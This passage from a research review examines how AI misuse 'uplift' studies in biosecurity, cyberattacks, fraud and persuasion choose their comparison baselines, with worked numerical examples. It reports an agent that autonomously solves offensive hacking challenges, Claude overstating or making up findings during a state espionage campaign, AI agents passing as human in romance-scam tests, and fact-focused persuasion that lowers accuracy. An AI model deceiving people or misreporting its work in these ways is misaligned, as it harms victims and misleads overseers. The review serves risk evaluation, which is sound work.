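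The estimate of revisionist uplift mixes the model's help with the benefit of extra time. Almost anyone can improve a plan by spending a second day on it, and no group spent a second day without the model. Sending half of the first group back with only a search engine would separate the two effects. Requiring a gain in both comparisons partly protects against this error, because extra time cannot explain generative uplift. But this requirement could miss a model that is poor at creating plans and good at correcting them. Such a model would most help people who already know enough to draft a plan, who are unlikely to be novices.

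### Novices or trained people

Most of these studies recruited novices, but their definitions of a novice differed. Hong and colleagues accepted people with up to two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques, and half of their participants came from biological fields. Amazon excluded people with a degree in the subject and, except in the nuclear field, required participants to have passed at least one relevant college course.

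The main reason to study novices is that they far outnumber trained biologists, so even a tiny improvement in their chances could add up. They also have the most to learn, which leaves a model more room to help.

Critics answer that past attackers were often well trained. People with graduate degrees led the biological programme of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, and US investigators attributed the anthrax letters of 2001 to a senior biodefence scientist. Trained people may lack only one or two things and can tell good advice from bad, so they should benefit first as models improve. If so, a trial of novices gives a late warning, because trained people will have had dangerous help for some time before novices start succeeding.

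The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that the kind of help AI gives also depends on the user's expertise. Non-experts get easier access to information but still lack practical skill, experts from neighbouring fields can use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, and experts in the field itself mostly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. A study that measures only whether people finish a task could miss most of what the last group gains.

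A rough calculation with invented figures shows what the dispute depends on. It assumes that one person in a million would attempt an attack, regardless of training.

| | Novices | Biologists with PhDs |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 300 million | 200,000 |
| Number who would attempt an attack | 300 | 0.2 |
| Chance of success without AI | 0% | 1% |
| Chance of success with AI | 0.01% | 10% |
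| Extra successes because of AI | 0.03 | 0.018 |

Here the novices add more risk, even though AI raises each expert's chance of success by 900 times as much as each novice's. If AI raised the novices' chance of success to only 0.001%, they would add 0.003 successes and the experts would account for most of the added risk. A trial of 153 people, or even 10,000, could not distinguish a success rate of 0.01% from one of 0.001%. The comparison also changes if biologists are more or less likely than other people to want to carry out an attack, or if an expert's attack would kill more people than a novice's.

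Two objections to focusing on experts are harder to dismiss. Some experts could already do serious harm without AI, and their baseline is so high that a model adds little. Experts are also hard to compare, because someone three years out of a PhD and someone with twenty years of experience differ far more than two beginners do. A crossover design reduces the second problem by having each expert do two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, in random order, so that each expert is their own control.

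The evidence on trained people is thinner, and it comes from plans and written answers instead of laboratory work. In OpenAI's 2024 study, the biologists' gain in accuracy was more than three times the students', although neither gain was statistically significant. According to the system card Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.5, PhD-level biologists scored 1.97 times as high on a virology planning task with the model as with the internet alone. These results fit the idea that expertise helps people get more out of AI, but they don't establish it, and nobody has run Active Site's trial with experts.

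For a developer deciding when to add safeguards, the argument about early warning deserves more weight than the number of people in each group, because safeguards have to be in place before the people they are meant to stop can succeed. For estimating how many attacks a model might add, both groups matter, and a study that recruits only one leaves researchers guessing about the other.

### System cards in late 2026

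Developers have been shifting their baselines from novices towards experts. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, a level it calls CB-1. For Opus 4 in 2025, it had said only that it could no longer rule this out. The open question was whether Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-2, the level at which a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon, and Anthropic decided, with some uncertainty, that it had not. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reaches the same two conclusions, partly because the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1.

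Unlike the novice trials, CB-2 uses a scarce human expert as the baseline, so evaluators have to judge whether the model's ideas and advice are as good as that expert's. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees that the model probably falls below CB-2 but criticises the evidence. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the key evaluations, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons, and Anthropic disclosed no independent check of its conclusion. The reviewers estimate that the human participants in one computational task had two to ten times the model's resources. If so, the human baseline was too high for a fair comparison, and the test could understate the model's capability.

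When the baseline is an earlier model, the measured improvement depends on which one is chosen. *Section 2*, an online summary of the tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that people using that model in a virology trial made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for the older Opus 4.5. The improvement is 2.3 errors over Opus 4.6 but 1.3 over Opus 4.5. Nobody in the trial produced a complete protocol with any of the three models.

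OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 included work that no novice trial has covered. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the company's account of a simulation in which the model ran a several-week laboratory project on harmless organisms without further human direction. OpenAI said it had not yet set a threshold for concerning uplift on this test. In a separate exercise, two leading pandemic scientists used a version of the model without safeguards and found it weak at coming up with new biological threats.

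The simulation matters because Active Site's novices had to do all the physical work themselves. *From Protocol to Pipette* points to an attacker who instead designs an experiment with AI and has trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. The practical obstacles that held the novices back would then largely disappear, and the large gains on computer-based tasks would become more relevant. To measure uplift for that attacker, researchers would need a control group with access to the same laboratory service but no AI.

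## Cyberattack and fraud studies and their baselines

Cyberattacks and much of the work of fraud happen on computers, so an AI system can carry out part of the crime itself. In the biology trials, by contrast, novices had to do all the laboratory work by hand. Until recently, uplift studies in cybersecurity also had a person do the work while a chatbot gave advice. RAND published a trial of that kind in May 2026, but a second RAND study four weeks later made it look out of date.

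### People with chatbots

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial in which 157 people attempted security challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, commissioned the trial to learn how much AI helps non-expert attackers. Half the participants had access to leading AI models, such as GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and half were in control groups without AI. The researchers divided participants into skill tiers, from novices to people with technical backgrounds.

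The main test consisted of three attack chains, each a series of linked tasks that make up a complete operation against a practice system. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 for technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. The uplift estimates were generally not statistically significant.

Splitting the participants by skill left small groups. If there were equal numbers of novices and technical participants, each comparison had about 39 people on each side and a margin of error of up to 22 points in either direction. The true uplift for novices on the easiest chain could therefore be close to zero or about twice the measured 18 points.

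AI helped novices most with the first questions in a chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that the model gave people basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, though these differences were not significant either.

Comparing completion times only among people who finish can understate AI's benefit. Suppose ten strong novices finish in four hours without AI and two hours with it, while ten weaker novices finish in five hours with AI but fail without it. The average time among finishers falls only from 4 hours to 3.5, a speedup of 1.14 times, even though the strong novices worked twice as fast and ten more people finished.

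Half of the people with AI had a model refuse at least one request, which slowed them down. The result therefore applies to attackers who use models with safeguards, whereas Hong and colleagues removed the filters for their biology trial.

*Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, studied even less skilled attackers. A "script kiddie" attacks computers with programs other people wrote. The study compared novices who had code generated by mid-2025 models with novices who had only the internet. The 38 participants made 101 attempts at eight tasks. Attempts with the code got an average of 0.88 steps further than those without it (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71), and the group with the code was ahead on seven of the eight tasks.

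A second analysis, which combined the separate results for each task, was less conclusive. It estimated a 59% chance (interval 46% to 72%) that a randomly chosen person with the code would do better than one without it, where 50% would mean no difference. Eight tasks are too few to settle whether the advantage would carry over to other tasks.

Among people who worked under both conditions, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers when they had the code. This fits RAND's larger gain for novices. But if the researchers ranked people by their scores without AI, some low scorers probably just had a bad day and would have moved closer to the top on their next attempt anyway.

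### Agents on the same challenges

In the second RAND study, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the trial's challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can run commands and work through a task instead of only answering questions. Using the publicly available Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, it solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers included no meaningful cybersecurity knowledge in their instructions and intervened only when a process stalled.

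| | Trial | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| Who did the work | People, half of them with AI models to consult | AI agents with light supervision |
| Models | Leading models of August 2025 and earlier | Public models of April 2026 |
| Time | Up to eight hours | Under an hour per challenge |
| Harder challenges | Almost nobody finished | Agents solved all of them |
| Control group | People without AI | None |

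The retest had no control group, but the trial's control group can partly substitute for one. People without AI almost never completed the harder challenges, so an agent that always does would raise their completion rate by nearly 100 percentage points. But this estimate combines two studies, and no novices took part in the retest. Sperisen and colleagues argue that anyone able to install Claude Code could get the same results, but they grant that some non-technical people would still find the installation daunting.

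The researchers also saw one model exploit progress that a different model had made on the same system. They treat this as a warning about victims who only partly repair the damage from an attack. It also suggests that at least one run did not start from the untouched system that a fair comparison requires.

The retest causes problems for uplift estimates that use a person consulting a chatbot as either the AI condition or the baseline. A study with chatbot users as its AI condition leaves out most of what AI can now do for an attacker. When chatbot users are instead the baseline for a newer model, the study counts everything agents have added since as uplift from that model.

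Suppose novices succeed at a hard challenge 2% of the time with a 2025 chatbot, 95% with a public agent from spring 2026 and 97% with a new model. The new model's uplift is 95 points over the chatbot and 2 points over the agent. An estimate should therefore specify the date of the baseline AI and whether the person or the software did the work.

Skill tiers also become less informative if an agent can do the technical work. They mattered in the trial because people had to understand and apply the advice. With an agent, attackers may differ more in how much they will spend, which targets they can find and what they can do with what they steal.

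Tests of this kind now go out of date quickly. *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, by the security-testing company Irregular, reports that the best scores on Cybench, a common hacking benchmark, rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. On the company's hardest private tasks, model scores rose from near zero in mid-2025 to about 60% by late autumn.

AISI uses simulated networks that require longer attacks, including one with 32 steps. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. It found that each time the computing power used for an attempt was multiplied by the same factor, performance improved by a similar amount, with no sign of levelling off. Uplift therefore depends on how much computing power the attacker uses as well as on the model. By May 2026, Claude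 Mythos Preview had completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts and an attack on a simulated industrial system in 3 of 10, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

Once every model solves every challenge, researchers can't use success rates to compare models. Sperisen and colleagues recommend adding defenders who can detect and respond to attacks. That would be more realistic, but the results would depend on how good the defenders were, so a study would need to describe them as carefully as its control group.

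### The cost of an attack

Another weakness of a success rate for a model working alone is that it includes no counterfactual. A model that solves a fifth of a set of challenges may be solving exactly the ones that a free tool already handles. The Google DeepMind paper *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking how much AI lowers the cost of an attack, and at which stage. It is also the source of the 10% test for bottlenecks mentioned earlier.

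The researchers first estimated what attacks cost without AI. Ten security experts at Google examined thirteen major attacks from 2010 onwards, including the WannaCry ransomware and the SolarWinds espionage campaign. For each stage of an attack, they estimated how many working days and how much money a typical Google security expert would need to repeat it without AI tools. The researchers priced labour at $500,000 a year and calculated each stage's share of the total cost.

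Preparing the malicious software and other material took an average of 36% of resources, the most of any stage, and was a bottleneck in nine of the thirteen attacks. Researching the target took 19% and was a bottleneck in seven. The least resource-intensive stage took 3%. If AI halved the resources needed for preparation, the whole attack would take 18% fewer resources, while halving those needed for the least intensive stage would save 1.6%. A benchmark with one challenge for each stage would give success at either the same weight.

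This approach also measures savings for attackers who would have succeeded without AI, which success rates don't show. The framework calls for measuring how long AI takes compared with people or non-AI tools, how much expertise the user still needs, and how easily the AI can repeat the task on other targets.

The paper still reports its own test results as success rates. Gemini 2.0 Flash, then an experimental model, solved 11 of 50 challenges, including 1 of the 12 hardest. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that AI at the time mainly increased attackers' speed and scale. That conclusion is reasonable given their evidence, which included more than 12,000 attempts by real attackers to use AI, but they did not measure how much time or money the model would save.

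The baseline also suits some attackers better than others. Suppose a stage takes 20 days of work and $10,000 of equipment. At about $2,000 a day, roughly the Google rate, labour is 80% of the cost. For a criminal who pays $200 a day, labour is only 29% of the cost, so AI that replaces it saves far less. A novice who could never do the work has no labour cost to compare, so the relevant price is what someone else would charge to do it.

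Averages can hide large differences between attacks. The final stage, in which attackers carry out their objective, cost an average of $525,000 with SolarWinds included and $16,500 without it. A model that made this stage cheaper could be very valuable to a few attackers but nearly worthless to most.

### A fraud study with no search group

Fraud requires less technical skill, so web search might be a strong alternative to AI, and an evaluation by AISI seems to support this. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) ran 20,088 evaluations of 14 models on romance scams, impersonation of chief executives, and identity theft. Another AI model graded the responses on two six-point scales developed with law-enforcement and policy experts. One scale measured whether a response was ready to use in a crime, and the other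 measured whether it provided information beyond what a web search would find.

On the first scale, 88.5% of responses scored 1 or 2, meaning the model refused, did not respond or gave only generic information. On the second, 67.5% scored 1 or 2, where a 2 meant information equivalent to basic search results. Mai and colleagues concluded that current text models provide relatively minimal uplift for fraud unless the user makes extensive efforts to get around safeguards.

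However, Mai and colleagues assumed the web-search comparison instead of measuring it by having people do the same tasks with a search engine. They acknowledge in their limitations that they relied on "expert intuition" about what standard online research would turn up, and they recommend a real comparison in future work. The study underestimates uplift if criminals are worse at searching than the experts supposed, and overestimates it if useful material is easier to find than they thought.

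AISI's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, a summary of the study, states the comparison more strongly, describing most outputs as creating "the same level of risk" as a basic internet search. That may be true, but the study can't establish it. A refusal also gives a fraudster less than a search would, so the low scores include both refusals and answers that added nothing new.

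A real fraudster would look for the most helpful model, so the average across 14 models also doesn't show how much help they would get. Two of the models were versions with the safety training removed. For readiness, 22.5% of their responses scored 4 or higher, compared with 5.6% for all 14 models. For information, the figures were 10.7% and 7.5%. The higher figures are the relevant ones for a criminal with access to such a model, but they also lack a measured search baseline.

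Romance scams may not be limited by access to information. Criminal groups run them from compounds where workers spend weeks befriending victims online. *Love, Lies, and Language Models (2025)*, which draws on interviews with 145 insiders and 5 victims, therefore used a human operative as the comparison. Its researchers tested how well an AI agent could build trust over seven days with people who did not expect to be talking to a machine. They concluded that leading models can convincingly pass as human in such exchanges.

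If an agent can do this work, a criminal group could save on wages even if it learns nothing new about fraud from the model. The two studies' conclusions, "minimal" uplift and an "imminent threat", can therefore both be right, because Mai and colleagues tested AI as an adviser and the other study tested it as a replacement for staff.

### Existing tools, criminal services and skilled labour

Someone who wants to commit a cybercrime can download a tool or pay somebody to do it instead of using AI. These options have existed for decades, and criminals have already tested many of them, so the easiest alternative to AI is unusually effective in cybercrime.

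*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime (2026)* examined how people in the cybercrime underground used AI. Until the end of 2025, AI mostly replaced copied code, error checking and cheat sheets, largely for people who were already skilled. Low-skilled criminals found little use for "vibe coding" (describing a program and having AI write it) because ready-made scripts already did the job. Vibe coding became widespread in the underground in 2026, but the paper, published that March, found that only skilled people used it effectively.

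The human studies suggest nearly the opposite, since novices seemed to gain most in them. One explanation is that a study sets everyone the same task, while real beginners choose crimes for which a tool already exists. AI would then help beginners with the study's task but add little to the crimes they would otherwise commit. Another explanation is that RAND's agents were newer than most of the tools in the underground data. A study could separate these explanations by giving its control group a list of common ready-made tools as well as web access, and testing both groups with current agents.

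Criminal services are a second alternative. *The Imitation Game (2025)* used AI chatbots posing as customers to engage 53 providers of illicit services across 98 Telegram groups. It found that the providers' prices did not follow a simple per-unit rate. An analyst pricing this alternative should therefore find out what the attacker's intended quantity would cost, instead of multiplying the price of one item.

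The advertised price also leaves out the customer's risks. The provider may not deliver, or may turn out to be an undercover investigator or a chatbot. Some providers may use AI themselves, in which case even a customer who has never used a chatbot has an AI-assisted alternative.

AI could also change the price of the third alternative, skilled labour. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* suggests that AI's most important effect on cybercrime may come through layoffs and a weak job market, which could push skilled developers towards crime. If this prediction came true, hired help would get cheaper, and a study that used hired help as its baseline would measure less uplift from AI even as AI increased the total amount of crime.

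Criminals may come to use free AI models as tools. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) predicts that people will share small open models without safeguards, as they already share hacking scripts.

### The dispute over an espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that used Claude, and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations and succeeded in a handful of cases. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work and called the campaign the first documented cyberattack carried out largely without human intervention at scale.

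In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, estimated that without AI such a campaign would have taken a team of about ten people. He said that the human operator could "scale themselves fairly dramatically". On this counterfactual, AI's contribution was to replace labour.

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that the techniques used in the campaign Anthropic disclosed were all "off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for the disclosure but said that outsiders could not tell which tasks AI had accelerated and which "could have been done with standard tooling". Anthropic's report supports part of this criticism. The group relied overwhelmingly on open-source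 security-testing tools, and Claude sometimes overstated or made up findings, so people had to check its work.

Klein and Beaumont could both be right, since Klein's argument is mainly about how many attacks one person can run, while Beaumont's is about whether the attacks were new. Irregular similarly describes the campaign as a case of AI making a skilled team more effective. Easterly's question remains unresolved. The alternative to Claude might have been three people with conventional automation, and probably wasn't ten people typing commands by hand, but no one has published an estimate for the three-person case.

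The comparison should also include the work of setting up the AI. Klein said the hardest part was building the software framework that directed Claude, which people had to do. Suppose building it took six person-months and each campaign then took one, while a human team would need ten per campaign. The first campaign would save 30% of the labour (7 person-months instead of 10), and each later one that reused the framework would save 90%. A single incident isn't enough to tell which figure is closer to the long-run saving.

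Even if Klein's estimate is right, a state can usually find ten hackers. AI would matter to it mainly if those hackers were busy elsewhere or the targets weren't worth their time. A small criminal group might be unable to find ten skilled people at all.

AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes an individual or small group with low to medium skill who used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries in under six weeks. Amazon's analysts judged that this scale would previously have required a significantly larger and more skilled team. The attacker relied on basic security weaknesses, mostly failed at anything harder, and moved on when a target was well defended.

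This is better evidence of uplift for less skilled attackers than GTG-1002 is, because the attacker repeatedly failed when they needed skills the AI didn't supply. The counterfactual is still a company's judgement about what the attacker could have done with ordinary tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026 (2026)* found it unclear more generally whether AI had enabled substantial attacks beyond the attackers' own level of sophistication.

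### Counting defenders' use of AI

Well-defended targets stopped the attacker in Amazon's case, and AI can help defenders too. AISI used AI models and coding agents to find weaknesses in its own cloud systems, and Anthropic used Claude to analyse data from its GTG-1002 investigation. Anthropic argues that the same abilities make Claude useful to attackers and crucial for defence. Sperisen and colleagues point out that tests covering only attacks leave out the benefit to defenders.

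Defenders' gains should not reduce the uplift figure itself, which describes what an attacker can do under stated conditions. They belong in the estimate of marginal risk, and how much they reduce it depends on who adopts the AI. An invented example gives an attack's chance of success in four situations:

| | Target without AI | Target with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker without AI | 10% | 4% |
| Attacker with AI | 30% | 15% |

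A test that covers only attackers would measure an uplift of 20 percentage points (30 − 10). If every attacker and every target adopts the new model, the chance of success rises by 5 points, from 10% to 15%. If only half the targets adopt it and attackers choose targets at random, the average chance is 22.5%, a rise of 12.5 points. But if attackers can find the targets that haven't adopted it, the rise is again 20 points. The attacker in Amazon's case did something like this by abandoning hard targets for softer ones, so the average improvement in defence can overstate the protection it provides.

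Estimates of how a model affects defense need a counterfactual as well. If defenders already had equally good AI from another source, an attack had a 4% chance of success before the new model, and giving the model to attackers raises that chance by 11 percentage points. A developer that credits its model with every vulnerability its customers fix makes the same mistake as a critic who blames the model for every attack in which someone used it. Some of those fixes would have happened with older models or ordinary scanning software.

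A release can also lower the total risk while providing substantial uplift. If every target in the example used AI but only a fifth of attackers did, attacks would succeed 6.2% of the time, compared with 10% before. (This is 0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 4%, assuming the number of attacks stays the same.) Defenders can gain this much because a repaired system is harder for everyone to attack, including people without AI. But they benefit only if they install the repairs before an attack, and an organisation that leaves known weaknesses open for months may face all of the added risk without any protection.

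## Persuasion studies and what they compare AI with

Persuasion has no clear sign of success, unlike malicious software, which either runs or doesn't. Someone who agrees with a propaganda article after reading it may have agreed beforehand, or may return to their old opinion within a month. Researchers therefore survey large groups and compare people exposed to an AI persuader with people exposed to something else, and the results depend heavily on what the second group was exposed to.

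| What the comparison group gets | What the result shows |
|---|---|
| No persuasive message | Whether AI can change minds at all |
| A static text | Whether a conversation adds anything to a written message |
| Human-written propaganda | Whether AI could replace a propagandist's writers |
| An argument with an ordinary person | Whether AI beats an untrained volunteer |
| An argument with a paid or professional persuader | Whether AI could replace skilled staff |
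| Campaign advertising | Whether a campaign should move money from adverts to chatbots |

Comparing AI messages with no message makes sense for a group that could not otherwise have reached the audience. For an agency that already employs writers, this comparison would count persuasion the writers would have achieved anyway as AI's effect. To study how chatbots affect society, Tappin, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* (2026), favours comparing them with the most likely alternative.

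The choice of baseline may also have legal consequences. The EU's AI Act bans manipulative AI that causes people to take a decision they "would not have otherwise taken", if significant harm results or is reasonably likely. Tappin found nothing in the Act or its guidelines that specifies what "otherwise" means. It could mean a world without the chatbot, or one with a less manipulative version.

### One survey, two baselines

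Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, made two of these comparisons in one survey of 8,221 American adults. They took six articles from covert, probably state-aligned propaganda campaigns originating in Iran or Russia, and had GPT-3, a language model that predates ChatGPT, write three articles on each topic. They gave the model a sentence or two containing the original article's main point, plus three unrelated propaganda articles to imitate. Each participant said whether they agreed with the main claim on four topics without reading an article and on two topics after reading one.

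| What people read | Agreed with the claim | Compared with no article | Compared with real propaganda |
|---|---|---|---|
| No article | 24.4% | – | −23.0 points |
| Real propaganda | 47.4% | +23.0 points | – |
| GPT-3, all articles | 43.5% | +19.1 points | −3.9 points |
| GPT-3, without articles that missed the point | 45.6% | +21.2 points | −1.8 points |
| GPT-3, better-written prompts | 46.4% | +22.0 points | −1.0 points |
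| GPT-3, better prompts and the best of three articles | 52.7% | +28.3 points | +5.3 points |

For every 1,000 people, 191 more agreed with the propaganda's claims after reading unedited GPT-3 articles than without reading any article, but 39 fewer than after reading the real propaganda. A newspaper could accurately report that AI propaganda increased agreement by more than three-quarters or that it was slightly less persuasive than what Iran and Russia already had, depending on the baseline.

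With some human help, GPT-3 did about as well as the original writers. Its 5.3-point lead in the last row is probably partly luck, because Goldstein and colleagues used the survey results themselves to pick the best GPT-3 article on each topic. A propagandist could test several drafts and keep the best one, but could do that with human drafts too, and this comparison included only one human article per topic.

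The survey did not measure uplift from lower costs, but Goldstein and colleagues point out that AI could let propagandists publish many versions of a story and spend the savings on fake accounts and websites. The survey took place in December 2021, so its percentages are no guide to current models.

### Conversations and static messages

Unlike an article, a chatbot can answer a reader's objections. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. In two of their three experiments, some participants read a 200-word persuasive message written by the model that others talked to. The conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message for GPT-4o and 52% more for GPT-4.5.

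GPT-4.5's conversations shifted opinion by about 10.5 percentage points compared with no persuasive conversation, but by only 3.6 points more than its short written message did. The message alone therefore produced roughly two-thirds of the effect. Because AI also wrote the message, the 3.6 points measure what conversation adds, not what AI adds over a human author.

Giving the model personal data, which many people worry chatbots will exploit, added an average of 0.43 points to its persuasiveness in these experiments, and no method of doing so added more than 1 point. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence worked much better, making it 27% more persuasive than a plain instruction to persuade. However, with the fact-heavy instruction, only 62% of the claims by one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

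### Ordinary people, debaters and canvassers

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI persuaded as well as people or better in some studies and worse in others, and that context explained much of the variation. One important difference between the studies is how skilled the human persuaders were and how hard they tried.

Salvi and colleagues' 2025 experiment had people debate either another person or GPT-4, and tested whether personal data about the opponent helped. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 was more likely than the human debaters to increase agreement. It also lists the experiment among studies that gave participants no financial reason to persuade well, which may understate how persuasive people can be.

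Liu, Salvi and colleagues therefore paid their human persuaders for success. In their main experiment, 888 people took a quiz with two possible answers to each question. Some worked alone, and others chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or with one of the 354 persuaders, who earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they were promoting. The promoted answer was wrong half the time.

| Promoted answer | Chose it with Claude | Chose it with a human persuader | Difference |
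|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 88.6% | 85.1% | 3.5 points |
| Wrong | 45.7% | 35.4% | 10.3 points |
| All questions | 67.5% | 59.9% | 7.6 points |

The row for wrong answers is the relevant one for misuse. Claude's lead over the human persuaders was about three times as large there as for correct answers, where the humans left little room for improvement. The percentages include people who would have chosen the promoted answer without any persuasion, so only the differences measure uplift. Claude also became less persuasive as the quiz went on, while the human persuaders did not, so a long-running scam might benefit less from AI than a single exchange would suggest.

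The persuaders in that study were motivated amateurs. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with much stronger human persuaders in four experiments, with 6,923 people as the audience. The first three experiments covered British policy issues and measured how far a text conversation moved opinion compared with a neutral chat.

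| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

AI won every time, but its uplift over the coached debaters was half its uplift over random workers. The debaters included four world champions and chose the issues themselves. Before their second attempt, they also practised against the AI that had beaten them. Hardly any campaign could hire debaters like these, so for most campaigns the canvassers or the random workers are a more realistic alternative to AI.

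The AI's advantage seems to come from speed and volume. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without these limits and about 12 with them.

Restrictions on the human persuaders may have exaggerated the gap between them and the AI. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, and persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. A real campaign worker could paste in prepared answers. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues acknowledge this, and they add that canvassers might do better in speech or face to face.

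The fourth experiment measured behaviour instead of opinion. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7p and the AI by about 21p. It is accurate to describe the AI's effect either as three times as large or as 14 or 15p larger. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizeable effects on behaviour such as signing petitions. However, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note that in that earlier work, the fact-heavy conversations that are best at changing opinions were less effective at producing action, so an opinion survey is a doubtful guide to what people will do.

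### Campaign advertising

Political campaigns usually spend their money on adverts, and two studies by overlapping teams compared AI with those adverts. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), 10,417 people talked to a Claude model, watched a video of a human advocate or saw something unrelated. The chatbots and the videos were about equally persuasive, even when the videos were ordinary campaign adverts of 30 to 60 seconds.

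Chatbots did better in later tests with newer models. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, surveyed 19,145 people in two experiments. Chatbots increased support by 20.3 points for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents, and an advert increased it by 13.5 points.

The result for their other issue, the minimum wage, is less certain. A technical fault replaced the advert with a blank page, so the researchers took their estimate of its effect from the 2025 study and adjusted it for differences between the participants. The adjustment reduced that estimate from 9.7 points to 5.9. The chatbots' effect was 13.6 points, so their lead was 7.7 points with the adjustment and would have been 3.9 without it. The second experiment, in November 2025, had no advert group.

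Both studies compare one conversation with one advert, although a conversation takes several times as long. The chatbot's larger effect is irrelevant to a campaign that can get only 30 seconds of a voter's time.

### Persuading people and reaching them

The experiments measure how many people change their minds once they are in front of the persuader. A campaign also has to get them there:

people persuaded = people reached × share of them persuaded

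In a survey, researchers pay participants to take part and stay attentive. Chen, Kalla and colleagues tested what happens without payment by advertising a chatbot on Meta's platforms. The ads cost $199.74 and produced 55 conversations, or $3.63 each, while running the chatbot cost about 5 cents a conversation. If each conversation has a 5% chance of producing a lasting change of opinion, as their survey suggested, persuading one voter costs about $74. Paying people to chat lowered this to between $48 and $53.

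Nearly 99% of the $74 cost per persuaded voter went on recruiting people to talk to the chatbot. A free chatbot would therefore save about 1%, whereas one that was twice as persuasive would halve the cost. Recruitment was also hard to scale up. When the researchers offered $1 for a conversation, 8,253 people saw the advert and 73 sent the chatbot at least two messages.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues estimate that persuading a voter with YouTube adverts costs $100, which is more than with the chatbot. This comparison depends on how much of each effect they assume would survive outside a survey. They assumed 100% for the chatbot and 1% for the adverts, the lowest of twelve experts' estimates for adverts. With the experts' median estimate of 14%, the adverts would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot. The researchers acknowledge that their assumptions may favour the chatbot,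 and they found that their paid survey participants were more willing to engage with it than people recruited through Meta.

Reach also varies more than persuasiveness. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, an earlier essay by Tappin, argues that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while the best messages are rarely even tens of times as persuasive as average ones. This supports Simon and Altay's view that reaching people is the main bottleneck for misinformation. Persuasiveness still matters because the two factors multiply, but a large uplift per conversation may add little to a campaign if few people want to have those conversations.

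The effects also fade.

| Study | Time since the conversation | Effect of AI | Effect of human persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues | One month | 36% to 42% remained | Not tested |
| Chen, Kalla and colleagues | Five weeks | 57% remained | 56% remained |
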